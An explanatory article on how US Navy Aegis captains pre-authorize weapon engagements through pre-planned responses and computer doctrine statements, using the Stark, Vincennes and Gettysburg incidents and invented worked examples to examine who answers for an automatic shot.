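# Pre-planned responses and Aegis doctrine statements: how a ship's captain authorizes automatic fire in advance and answers for it

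## Why a warship decides some shots in advance

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It links a ship's radars, computers and weapons so that the crew can find, track and shoot at aircraft, missiles, surface vessels and submarines. Only one of its four engagement settings, Auto-Special, launches a missile with no further human action, and it does so only against objects that meet conditions the ship's commanding officer (the captain, whatever his or her rank) has approved beforehand. These conditions are set out in doctrine statements, which are rules in the Aegis computer that determine what the system does with any object matching them. Crews also prepare pre-planned responses, which are written instructions for what the sailors on duty should do when a specified event occurs. Both move a decision about lethal force from the moment of attack to an earlier,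 calmer time, and both leave it unclear who is responsible for the shot.

### The system and its software

The Navy designed Aegis to protect ships against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles and threats on and under the water. It began developing the system in the 1970s and first deployed it in 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program*. Ticonderoga-class cruisers and Arleigh Burke-class destroyers carry it. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as "a total weapon system, from detection to kill", built around a radar that can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles at the same time.

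Command and Decision, the computer element at the core of the system, merges reports from several sensors into tracks. Each track records one detected object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. For the rest of the engagement, both the crew and the computer work from the track rather than the object itself, so if the assigned identity is wrong, any decision to fire is based on that error.

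Several versions of the Aegis software, which the Navy calls baselines, are at sea in 2026. *Aegis Modernization Program*, the fiscal year 2025 report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes two families. The Baseline 9 series runs on cruisers and destroyers with the older SPY-1 radar, and the Navy plans six releases within the series' current build. Baseline 10 runs with the newer SPY-6 radar, and the first destroyer to carry it, USS Jack H. Lucas, reached the Navy in June 2023. Testers do not expect to finish with Baseline 10 until fiscal year 2028, and DOT&E judged one Baseline 9 release, 9.2.3, not operationally suitable because of poor reliability and availability. In May 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026), which builds the system, announced that it had delivered Baseline 9.C3.0 and that updates would now follow every six months. Ships do not receive a release as soon as it is delivered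 to the Navy, and older versions stay in use for years. In 2019, DOT&E was still describing work to upgrade Baseline 5.3, a version for 21 destroyers and 2 cruisers.

These differences probably matter less here than one might expect from the numbers. Seapower's *Lockheed Seeks to Field Aegis Combat System Capabilities Faster Through Baseline 10*, a trade report, described Baseline 10 as operating much as Baseline 9 did, with a different radar. That description is general, though, and does not specifically address doctrine statements.

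### Who stands between a contact and a launch

The crew fights the ship from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens inside the hull. Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, reported that between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch there. A retired cruiser captain told him that an outsider walking in would find the room calm. Everyone wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

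The captain is in command at all hours but cannot always be in that room, so a tactical action officer leads the watch and fights the ship on the captain's behalf, within whatever authority the captain has delegated. Console operators work under that officer. The U.S. Navy's *Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), a task list for sailors who work many of these consoles, assigns junior petty officers to track air contacts, verify replies from identification friend or foe equipment (IFF, which queries an aircraft's transponder), resolve conflicts over a contact's identity and recommend a classification. It assigns chief petty officers, three pay grades higher, to manage the engagement of air targets.

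The layers are older than Aegis in its present form. In *Division Officer Training*, an earlier text for junior officers, the trackers and an identification operator work under a tracking supervisor, who reports to a weapons coordinator. Information therefore passes through several people before it reaches the officer who decides, and the order then passes back down. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (Aegis) (FCA)* (2025) lists engaging air targets as a core task for the same junior grade of fire controlmen, the sailors who operate and maintain Aegis. So the person who completes a launch may rank far below the person who chose it, even when no step is automated.

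### The steps of an engagement

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, defines an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, 2021). For a ship under air attack, the sequence has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Suppose a single object approaches a destroyer. The radar detects it and the computer opens a track. The watch identifies the track from its IFF reply, speed, height, any electronic signals it emits, and reports from other ships and aircraft. Someone with the authority to fire decides to shoot. Operators select a weapon while the Weapon Control System, another Aegis computer element, calculates the timing and the interception point. The ship fires. The watch then assesses whether the missile hit, and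 if it missed, part of the sequence begins again. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy laboratory that helps develop and test Aegis, describes the system as cutting the time from detection to engagement to seconds.

Machines took over most of the detecting, tracking and calculating long ago. Identification is harder, and the officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz kept returning to it. A former destroyer captain told him that an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots toward the aircraft carrier, is in all likelihood a friendly F-18, and other systems on the ship would soon confirm it. But in the Red Sea an attack drone could appear at the same bearing and range, perhaps somewhat lower, and the watch or the radar might swap the two tracks. Crews train to select the track, look at it, verify it and interrogate it again. He said this is hard with a couple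 of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft that have missiles and drones among them.

Clutter also makes threats harder to judge, because false returns can look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. The same officer worried that a watch that dismisses such returns all day will one day dismiss a missile. The cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite error in December 2024, when it fired on two friendly jets and hit one (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

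### How little time there is

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the surface of the sea curves away beneath them. A missile that skims the waves therefore stays hidden until it comes over the horizon, and the distance at which it appears depends on its own height as well as the radar's, a point that the training text *Antenna Height and Speed* makes with a diagram. The usual formula, as in *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, takes heights in feet and gives the range in nautical miles:

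range = 1.23 × (√radar height + √target height)

These example figures do not describe any particular ship or missile. With the radar at 50 feet and the missile at 15 feet, the range is 1.23 × (7.07 + 3.87), or about 13.5 nautical miles. A missile flying at 600 knots covers that distance in about 81 seconds. At 1,320 knots, roughly twice the speed of sound, it takes about 37 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the ship's own missile needs time to reach the incoming one. Again for illustration, the crew might take 20 seconds to identify the track and decide to fire. If the two missiles fly at the same speed, they meet halfway.

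| Speed of incoming missile | Time from horizon to ship | Distance from ship at interception | Time left if the shot misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 knots | 81 seconds | 5.1 nautical miles | 30 seconds |
| 1,320 knots | 37 seconds | 3.1 nautical miles | 8 seconds |

A ship may have time for a second attempt against the slower missile, but against the faster one it hardly has time to detect that the first has failed. A taller mast helps only modestly because the radar's range grows with the square root of its height. Raising the radar from 50 feet to 100 adds about 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 10 against the faster one.

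The watch has less time for each decision when several missiles arrive at once. If four of the slower missiles cross the horizon together and the watch spends 20 seconds deciding on each in turn, the decisions take 80 of the 81 seconds available. This is a saturation attack, one with more simultaneous threats than the watch can handle one by one. According to Work, designers gave air defense systems such as Aegis an automatic mode for this case.

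The calculation leaves out the weather and any tracking data the ship receives from elsewhere. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, reproduces data from 20 Navy live-fire exercises in which the range at which radar established a track varied with conditions by as much as a factor of three to four. Some layers of air bend radar energy along the surface, so the radar can detect a sea-skimming missile many tens of miles beyond the horizon, while others create gaps where it detects nothing. Morton (2016), in *The Aegis Warship*, describes a network through which an aircraft high above the fleet supplies tracking data, so that the ship can fire at targets its own radar cannot yet detect. With favorable air conditions or a good network, the watch may have minutes, but a captain still has to plan for the shorter warning time. The 1,320-knot figure is plausible, since Filipoff cites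 a 2005 Defense Science Board report that Russia had already deployed at least three types of supersonic anti-ship missile that either skim the sea or dive from high altitude.

### A script for people, a rule for the computer

A captain who accepts this arithmetic can do some of the deciding beforehand, in two quite different ways.

A pre-planned response lists actions for the sailors on watch to carry out when a trigger occurs. It saves time because they don't stop to discuss the actions or ask permission. A sailor still has to recognize the trigger and act, and a sailor who notices something odd about the track can say so.

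A doctrine statement goes into the computer, where Command and Decision compares every track with the statement's conditions and applies the stated action to each one that fits. It does this as fast for the fortieth track as for the first, but it checks only those conditions. If whoever wrote the statement overlooked a case, it will be missed unless a watchstander happens to notice and intervene.

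The Navy's task list for fire controlmen uses different verbs for pre-planned responses and doctrine statements. Junior sailors "perform" pre-planned responses to the captain's battle orders, which are the captain's written instructions on how to fight the ship. More senior petty officers "develop", "input" and "activate" doctrine statements, and chiefs "validate" them.

In most military writing, "doctrine" means nearly the opposite of a computer rule. The Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001) reproduces the Defense Department's definition of the time, which describes doctrine as fundamental principles that guide the actions of military forces and calls it "authoritative but requires judgment in application". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* gives judgment even more weight. Since January 2019, joint doctrine has counted as official advice, with the commander's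 judgment "paramount in all situations". An Aegis doctrine statement, however, leaves no room for judgment in application, because a track either meets its conditions or does not. People must exercise judgment earlier, when they write the statement, approve it and switch it on, or else a watchstander must override it.

The two senses share a purpose. The same Navy command quotes an officer named Knox, who wrote in 1915 that doctrine should let subordinates act promptly and in line with the commander's intentions "without the necessity for referring each decision to superior authority". A doctrine statement lets a computer do the same. Sailors also switch easily between the two senses. After missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy's surface warfare development center reported, in a passage Filipoff quotes, that it had updated its Aegis and radar "doctrines", evidently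 meaning settings in the machines, to suit the local environment.

### Whose decision it is

Work classes Aegis as a human-supervised autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated it can select and engage targets while operators watch and can override it. A person firing an ordinary homing missile picks the target before activating the weapon, whereas a person activates Aegis in its automatic mode before the target appears. Activation is therefore the human decision, and Work holds that responsibility for it cannot ever pass to a machine. Some participants in the debate over autonomous weapons also want a person to be able to halt the weapon at every step. Work considers that unrealistic as a blanket rule, and it is hard to disagree with him when a missile leaves eight seconds for a second try at stopping it.

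Excluding the machine still leaves open which person answers for the shot. Another of Work's principles complicates the question by requiring anyone who authorizes the use of such a system to have sufficient information about its expected performance, the intended target, the environment and the context, including whether noncombatants are present. A captain who approves a doctrine statement three weeks before an attack can know how the system performs and what sort of missile to expect, but not that an airliner will be running late that evening or that a friendly jet will be returning with a dead transponder. The sailors on watch may know these things or be able to find out, but they did not choose the conditions for firing and have perhaps 20 seconds to question them. A petty officer typed in the statement, and a chief validated it. Engineers far from the ship determined how the computer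 would interpret it, and commanders above the captain set the limits within which anyone aboard could fire. If the choice to shoot was made weeks before the missile appeared, it is unclear which of these people made it.

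## Pre-planned responses and battle orders: scripts the captain gives the watch

The captain's part of that choice begins with the written battle orders and the pre-planned responses that go with them. The Surface Warfare Officers School (SWOS), which prepares naval officers for command, taught the subject with a set of slides. *Surface Officer Warfare School Documents*, an index on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, lists them under the course for prospective commanding officers. SWOS's *Battle Orders References* cites a tactical note from 1994, so the slides probably date from the second half of the 1990s.

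Newer guidance for captains is hard to find. The Navy keeps its doctrine library behind a military login, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025). That guide is for staff officers, and the U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021) covers fleets and campaigns, not how one ship fights. The Navy's 2025 task list for fire controlmen still includes pre-planned responses to the captain's battle orders, so the practice survives, but captains today may learn different details.

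### What battle orders contain

SWOS recalled that in the late 1980s some captains had no battle orders, some had a single page about fighting and winning, and others had nearly a book. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of the crew. The Navy afterward directed captains to write battle orders in a common format. SWOS thought the orders had become "very accurate and usable", though it was partly judging its own students' work.

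SWOS's *Battle Orders* lists minimum contents, starting with the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship. The captain also states where the ship departs from its class manuals, the condition of its equipment, which modes the crew should use, how the watch communicates inside the ship, how the weapons depend on the engineering plant, and how the ship will support any embarked senior commander. SWOS's *Battle Orders Required Contents* adds a part that the captain renews daily, with an estimate of the tactical situation and the specific actions he or she wants. SWOS expected the watch to rely on this estimate more than on any other source.

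The captain can start from the ship's combat system manual. The U.S. Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for technical manuals, requires that manual to describe the first response to any normally expected threat. That response is for a ship in readiness condition I, with the whole crew at battle stations. The Stark was in condition III when it was attacked, with about a third of its crew at battle stations. A surprise attack is much more likely to come when a ship is in condition III, so the captain has to work out what a third of the crew can do in the first minute.

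SWOS left the most important question to future captains. It told them to decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer over weapons release (permission to fire) and to write the answer in the battle orders. Under this advice, one captain might let the officer fire at anything that meets a written description, while another might want the officer to call first unless a missile is already in the air.

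SWOS recommended engagement criteria (conditions a contact must meet before the watch may engage it) or pre-planned responses for a ship that moves rapidly from peace to combat, calling them an excellent way "to ready weapons for engagement". This is narrower than advice to plan the firing itself in advance. Loading a launcher or switching on a fire control radar takes time but does not commit the ship to firing.

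SWOS's *Ship Systems Configuration* recommends grading weapons readiness in postures called Three, Two and One, with a "Tactical" mode for heightened readiness. One word then stands for a long list of switch settings, which saves time if everyone knows which posture is in force. But on the Stark, the captain believed the ship was in Condition III Yellow, while the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed it was in Condition III White, a lower state of alert. As a result, the weapons control officer had not set up his console, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

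### The parts of a pre-planned response

A complete response specifies the trigger, the immediate actions, who may order them, the reports the watch must make, and what cancels it.

The Stark had a real script with several of these parts, set by the regional commander rather than the ship's captain. In August 1986 the commander specified the exact words that American ships in the Gulf must radio to an approaching aircraft that was unidentified or potentially hostile. The U.S. Navy (2018) released that wording with its investigation of the attack. The first call asked the aircraft to identify itself and state its intentions. If the aircraft kept approaching without answering, gave an unclear answer, or answered and then maneuvered threateningly, the ship had to warn it that it was standing into danger and might face defensive measures. After any warning, the ship had to report to the regional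 commander.

At about 9:03 p.m., with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send the standard warning. The tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned toward the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The jet fired its first missile at about 9:07. The first radio call went out at 9:08, in words that did not match the script, and the missile hit a minute later. Before taking the first step of the script, the watch had already organized itself to collect data for the report it would have to file as the last step.

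The regional commander's rules used "shall" for requesting identification, but only from potentially hostile contacts, so the watch still had to judge whether a contact was potentially hostile. The tactical action officer expected this jet to fly harmlessly past, as Iraqi aircraft did every day.

Three days earlier, another Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Coontz requested identification at 39 miles. While waiting for a reply, its crew turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff launcher, which fires decoys that confuse a missile's radar. The jet never turned toward the Coontz, so it is unknown whether these steps would have defeated an attack. All of them were reversible, and a captain could have listed them in advance without authorizing anyone to shoot.

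A script also has to make clear to the watch what they are doing. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accidental launch in which an operator asked to "arm and tune" the missiles and a coordinator passed the request up to the tactical action officer, who granted it. Every permission came from the proper person, but the operators at the missile mount did not know which ships they were tracking, only that others had told them to track and engage.

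Drafters may forget the cancel line because they are thinking about the attack. When the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in 2024, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to *Five minutes of chaos* in the Marine Corps Times.

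### A worked example

The following script for a suspected inbound missile, including its numbers, is invented. The right-hand column shows what each line leaves to the watch.

| Part | Line in the script | Judgment left to the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unidentified track below 200 feet and faster than 450 knots will pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship, or a lookout reports a missile | Whether the track is still "unidentified" |
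| Action 1 | The first person to see it shall call "missile inbound" and the bearing | None |
| Action 2 | Operators shall assign a missile to the track, arm the decoy launchers and report ready | None |
| Action 3 | The officer in charge on the bridge shall turn the ship so that its weapons can bear | Which way to turn, and whether it is safe |
| Action 4 | The tactical action officer may fire on judging the track hostile | Whether to fire |
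| Who may order | The tactical action officer, or the weapons coordinator if that officer does not answer within five seconds | None |
| Report | The tactical action officer shall tell the captain at once and the group commander after the first shot, without waiting for a reply | None |
| Cancel | Anyone who recognizes the track as friendly or harmless shall call "hold fire"; only the captain or tactical action officer may resume | Whether the evidence is good enough |

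The captain has decided nearly everything here in advance except whether to fire. If Action 4 read "shall fire" and dropped the test of hostility, the tactical action officer would only have to judge whether the track was unidentified. If the captain then replaced "unidentified" with "no valid IFF reply", the officer would have nothing left to judge, and a computer could apply the rule. That rule would also apply to a friendly jet returning low and fast with a dead transponder.

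The cancel line also carries a risk. Letting anyone stop the firing protects that jet, but a nervous sailor who calls "hold fire" during a real attack may use up the only seconds the ship had to defend itself. A captain who thinks this is the greater danger could let only two or three named stations make the call, though a sailor elsewhere who sees the mistake would then have to persuade one of them first.

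### Choices in the drafting

Narrowing the trigger reduces mistakes but leaves the watch less time. If the captain adds a condition that the ship must first detect the missile's seeker radar, and the seeker switches on 6 nautical miles out, the watch has 36 seconds against a 600-knot missile instead of the 81 it would have had from the horizon. At 1,320 knots it has about 16 seconds, which is too short for a crew that needs 20 seconds to identify a track and decide to fire.

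After the attack on the Stark, American commanders issued revised rules emphasizing that a captain need not wait for a shot before responding to hostile intent, according to a US military account held by The Black Vault, an online archive of released documents. Responding earlier gives a ship more time, but it requires the watch to infer what a pilot means to do. A captain can avoid some of this difficulty by using two triggers, a broad one for readying weapons and a narrower one for firing them, roughly as the Coontz's crew did.

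The choice between "shall" and "may" depends mostly on whether the watch can undo the action. "Shall" suits arming a decoy launcher, because repeating the step needlessly does little harm and hesitating can do a great deal. For firing, "may" leaves room for a person's judgment, but that person might wait too long. Even when the order says "may", the ship must defend itself, because the standing rules of engagement issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff give unit commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

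A captain must also decide how many scripts to write. The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones on a ten-month deployment (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). A drone flying at 100 knots would not meet the 450-knot trigger in the example. It would also take about eight minutes to cover the distance the slower missile covers in 81 seconds, leaving ample time to call the captain. Missiles and drones should therefore have different scripts. But the more scripts there are, the longer the watch needs to work out which one applies, and under pressure it may pick the wrong one.

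### How scripts fail

A harmless contact can meet a script's trigger if the crew misidentifies it. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. The captain believed it was hostile and a threat to his ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The captain himself decided to fire, but any script triggered by "hostile fighter approaching" would have had the same result, however carefully its actions were worded.

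Two scripts can also conflict. The missile script calls for the ship to turn, while the script for landing a helicopter calls for a steady course. Engineers have their own scripts for machinery faults, some of which require them to stop an engine just when the bridge needs speed. Ships in tight waters often set "restricted maneuvering", under which engineers keep the machinery running until the bridge agrees to stop it. SWOS warned that this might not suit battle well, and advised captains to consider a separate philosophy for maneuvering in combat. The simplest fix is to add a line stating which script takes priority, but this requires someone to notice the conflict before the attack.

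Crews usually find such conflicts by rehearsing. An older U.S. Navy training instruction describes teams aboard each ship that brief the watch, run a drill, play the other parties and debrief everyone. But these teams cannot rehearse what other ships and aircraft will do. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had operated with its carrier strike group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down the jet, and that a planned ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two days. The investigators counted the lack of joint training among the causes.

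A watch can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. The Stark's crew had already filed the reports required after warning an aircraft, so the watch had presumably used the radio script before, and every earlier aircraft had flown on. The crew may have come to treat the warning as routine paperwork.

### Who checks the orders

SWOS taught that battle orders should be clear, concise and so thoroughly discussed that nobody doubts the captain's intentions, but checking was uneven. SWOS told future captains that their orders would get their most thorough initial review at the school, before they took command. Later the afloat training group, which assesses ships' crews, would take "a checklist approach", confirming that the orders existed and that the crew fought by them. A captain's immediate superior or battle group commander might read them, and had done so in recent years, "but not in every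 case".

SWOS said the most thorough review should come from the ship's own war council and watch teams. They are the right people to find out whether an operator can finish Action 2 in time, but they are less well placed to tell the captain that a trigger is too broad, because they work for the captain. The Gettysburg investigators found a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. In the system SWOS described, a captain could take a script into combat without any superior having read it, though the sailors who would carry it out were supposed to have discussed it line by line.

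## Doctrine statements: rules the captain gives the computer

A captain can go beyond giving the watch a script by entering some of the same conditions in the ship's computer. The watch then no longer has to recognize when those conditions are met, and under one of the four engagement settings, nobody has to order the shot.

### Conditions joined to an action

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, describes doctrine statements as "if-then" logic that an operator enters at a console. Its list of possible conditions comes from a 1987 engineering article. Some conditions set limits on a track's position (range, bearing, altitude or grid position) or motion (course, speed, whether it is inbound, and how close it will pass if it holds its course). The remaining conditions cover the track's assigned identity, its IFF reply, and whether it is in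 the air, on the surface or underwater.

Whoever writes the statement must describe an attack by signs that the sensors can measure, because a track does not record a pilot's purpose. Those signs must distinguish missiles from most harmless aircraft.

Some conditions depend more on human judgment than others. The radar measures range and speed, but an identity may come from a watchstander, another ship or another rule in the computer. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that one unit on the fleet's shared data link can force an identity onto a track even when another unit disagrees. A statement that fires only at tracks labeled hostile may therefore rely on a label supplied by someone on a different ship.

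*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003), a master's thesis by a Navy lieutenant, distinguishes weapons doctrine from three other kinds of doctrine statement. IFF doctrine makes the system query aircraft automatically within ranges and bearings that the watch sets. Identification doctrine classifies tracks whose height, speed and course fit a pattern, and crews typically use it for airliners because airliners fly predictably. Drop-track doctrine removes what looks like clutter before it reaches the screens.

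The weapons rules depend on these other rules. If drop-track doctrine discards a faint missile as clutter, the computer has no track to compare with a weapons statement, so even a sound statement will miss the missile. If IFF doctrine does not cover a certain bearing, a friendly jet there may show no reply because the ship never sent it a query. The former destroyer captain said that clutter settings have to suit the exact location, down to the temperature and the amount of sand in the air.

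Combat systems other than Aegis also use automatic rules of this kind. The U.S. Navy's general specification for combat system manuals requires each manual to explain how operators enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". It must also describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes, so that the people developing the ship's doctrine know the system's limits.

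### The four settings

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of the engagement settings. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the settings and had a crew demonstrate them on simulated targets. In the table, a firing solution means the calculations the ship needs to hit the track.

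| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track and supports the crew's calculations | Choose the track, work through the engagement and order the shot |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution for a track that meets the statement | Complete the remaining steps, decide to fire, and fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the work, up to a missile that is ready to launch | Take a positive action, such as pressing the fire button |
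| Auto-Special | Completes the engagement and fires | Nothing, though a person can step in to stop it |

Manual applies when no weapons doctrine is active. The other three settings are types of doctrine statement that the captain adds to it. The name "Auto SM" is misleading because a person still fires the SM, the Navy's Standard Missile. "Auto-Special" fires by itself only if the Fire Inhibit Switch, the keyed switch that blocks all launches, is at green.

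Auto SM and Auto-Special differ in what happens when nobody acts. Suppose the sailor at the console is busy with another track for ten seconds. The ship does not fire under Auto SM, and it may be lost if the track is an incoming missile. Under Auto-Special it fires, which may kill the pilot if the track is a friendly jet. Semi-Auto and Auto SM differ much less, because both wait for a person. But under Auto SM the computer has already matched the track to the statement and prepared its own missile, so a tired sailor might press the button merely because everything is ready. Whether the sailor is making a decision by pressing it depends on what else the sailor knows and has time to check.

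Montgomery interviewed combat systems operators from Aegis ships, who thought that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should always decide whether to use lethal force. She writes that the Navy deliberately designs doctrine statements to include a human step before the engagement. If so, most weapons statements on a ship in ordinary service probably stop short of Auto-Special.

Scharre's account is eight years old and depends heavily on one officer, who was proud of the system and responsible for teaching it. Other sources support parts of it. Calfee, writing 15 years earlier, describes weapons doctrine that either readies a missile and waits for someone to push the fire button or completes the engagement, which matches Scharre's distinction between Auto SM and Auto-Special. Montgomery confirms that crews write the statements, though she cites Scharre for some of her description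 of Aegis. The Navy's 2025 task list still covers doctrine statements, so the basic arrangement has evidently lasted, but newer software could have changed the four names and exactly how the work is divided between them.

### Mixing settings and grouping statements

Each statement has its own setting, so the ship as a whole is not in a single mode. Scharre gives the example of a captain who uses Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. When both statements are active, the setting that applies to a track depends on which statement the track meets.

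Captains have good reason to treat missiles and drones differently. An active-duty surface warfare officer told Ziezulewicz that he can recognize a missile by where it comes from and how fast it moves, but that drones "just act like airplanes". A statement written to cover slow drones would also have to cover other slow tracks, including helicopters and jets coming in to land. A captain might reasonably let the computer fire at fast, low objects but use Semi-Auto for slow ones, since the watch has minutes to examine a slow drone.

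Crews get the characteristics of likely threats before a deployment and, according to Montgomery, should update their doctrine statements when the ship moves to another region. Scharre notes that a destroyer in the Western Pacific might carry different statements from one in the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. The officers and senior enlisted sailors on the ship's doctrine review board begin this work months ahead, and the captain approves the result.

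Crews then group the statements into packages. Galluch told Scharre that a captain can bring up all the statements with one button, some with one button, or each individually. The two broad sets of packages are non-saturation doctrine, for times when the watch can examine each possible threat carefully, and saturation doctrine, for saturation attacks. Galluch said Auto-Special belongs in a "kill or be killed" situation.

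Tasks other than missile defense can contribute to overloading the watch. Galluch gave the example of ten or twelve people who are controlling fighters, fighting small patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. On a quieter day, the same watch might handle one or two missiles by hand, so the boundary between the two sets depends on what else the crew is doing.

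A track must meet every condition in a statement but only one statement in a package, so adding conditions to a statement makes the ship less likely to fire, while adding statements to the package makes it more likely. Suppose a captain narrows one Auto-Special statement to exclude friendly jets that fly at 480 knots. This does not protect those jets if another Auto-Special statement in the package covers the same bearing and accepts anything above 400 knots. A track might also meet both an Auto SM and an Auto-Special statement, so the captain needs to know which one governs it.

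Galluch said that crews test how their statements overlap. But in her interviews, Montgomery found that operators distrusted Aegis in its more automatic modes partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. Both accounts can be true, because a review board may have worked through the overlaps while many of the people on watch have not.

### Five tracks and one rule

The following statement and all its values are invented. It uses Auto-Special, so the ship fires without asking anyone if:

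bearing is between 030° and 120° AND range is under 12 nautical miles AND height is under 500 feet AND speed is over 450 knots AND the track is closing AND there is no friendly IFF reply

Five tracks appear, all of them closing on the ship.

| Track | Bearing | Range (nautical miles) | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Friendly reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 075° | 11 | 20 | 600 | No | Ship fires |
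| Airliner at cruising height | 060° | 10 | 31,000 | 460 | No | Ship does not fire |
| Friendly fighter coming in to land | 090° | 4 | 400 | 140 | Yes | Ship does not fire |
| Friendly fighter with a lost transponder reply | 100° | 8 | 300 | 480 | No | Ship fires on a friend |
| Sea-skimming missile from another direction | 200° | 11 | 20 | 600 | No | Ship misses the threat |

The statement was written for targets like the missile in the first row. The landing fighter fails two conditions, so it would be safe even if its transponder stopped working. The airliner has less protection than it seems to, because it meets every condition except height. Its transponder is working but sends a civilian code, and in this example only the encrypted military reply counts as friendly. The height condition still protects it well, because airliners do not normally fly at 450 knots below 500 feet.

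Scharre argues that automation might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988. The airliner was sending an IFF reply and following a commercial route, he writes, and well-crafted Aegis doctrine "should not have fired". Under the example statement, the computer would not have fired, because the airliner was far above 500 feet. But under a statement that covered any closing track labeled hostile, the computer would have repeated the crew's mistake. A doctrine statement also does not forbid anything. If its conditions are not met, the computer does not fire under that statement, but the captain can still order the shot, as the captain of the Vincennes did.

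The friendly fighter in the fourth row is shot down because the statement treats an aircraft whose reply is missing the same way it treats a missile. Replies do get lost or arrive faulty. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists out-of-date IFF displays and missing encrypted replies among the problems investigators recorded on that cruiser.

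A person might have noticed other evidence. Calfee built a simulation in which artificial watchstanders classify an aircraft by adding up points, with high totals counting as hostile. A very low track gets 100 points, a very fast one another 100, and an approaching one 50. A missing encrypted reply adds 50, and failure to answer a radio call adds 25. A friendly point of origin subtracts 100, and radar signals of a friendly type subtract 400. The fighter with the lost reply would score as follows:

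100 + 100 + 50 + 50 + 25 − 100 − 400 = −175

In Calfee's scheme that total means "unknown". Even with its radar off, the fighter would score 225, and the threshold for "hostile" is 450 at the highest threat level. Calfee acknowledged that several values in his simulation were subjective, so these numbers don't show how often a real watch identifies aircraft correctly. They do show how the two methods differ. Adding up evidence lets a friendly radar signal outweigh a dead transponder, but the example statement has no condition for radar signals, so the fighter's signal makes no difference.

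### What a tighter condition costs

The captain can change the statement to exclude the friendly fighter, but each way of doing so creates or worsens another problem.

| Change | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum speed from 450 to 550 knots | The ship does not fire on the fighter at 480 knots | The ship ignores a missile at 500 knots |
| Lower the maximum height from 500 to 100 feet | The ship does not fire on the fighter at 300 feet | The ship ignores a missile at 200 feet until it descends |
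| Cut the range from 12 to 6 nautical miles | The watch gains up to 45 seconds to identify the fighter | A 600-knot missile is 36 seconds away when the ship reacts, down from 72 |
| Exclude tracks that the watch has identified as friendly | The fighter is safe if the watch recognizes it | A missile that someone has mislabeled as friendly gets through |
| Extend the sector to all bearings | The ship fires at the missile from 200° | A friendly jet with no reply is in danger from every direction |

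The first four changes tighten the statement, and each makes it easier for some missile to get through. The last change loosens the statement to catch a missile, but puts more friendly aircraft at risk. Widening a 90-degree sector to a full circle would put four times as many at risk if the aircraft were spread evenly around the ship. The increase could be larger, because a sensible captain would have pointed the original sector away from the carrier and its jets.

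If intelligence shows that every missile in the region flies faster than 560 knots, raising a statement's minimum speed to 550 spares most friendly jets without excluding any of those missiles. This is a strong reason to write statements for a particular region. But the statement then depends on the intelligence being accurate and current. If an enemy brings in a missile that flies slower than 550 knots, the statement won't cover it until someone lowers the minimum.

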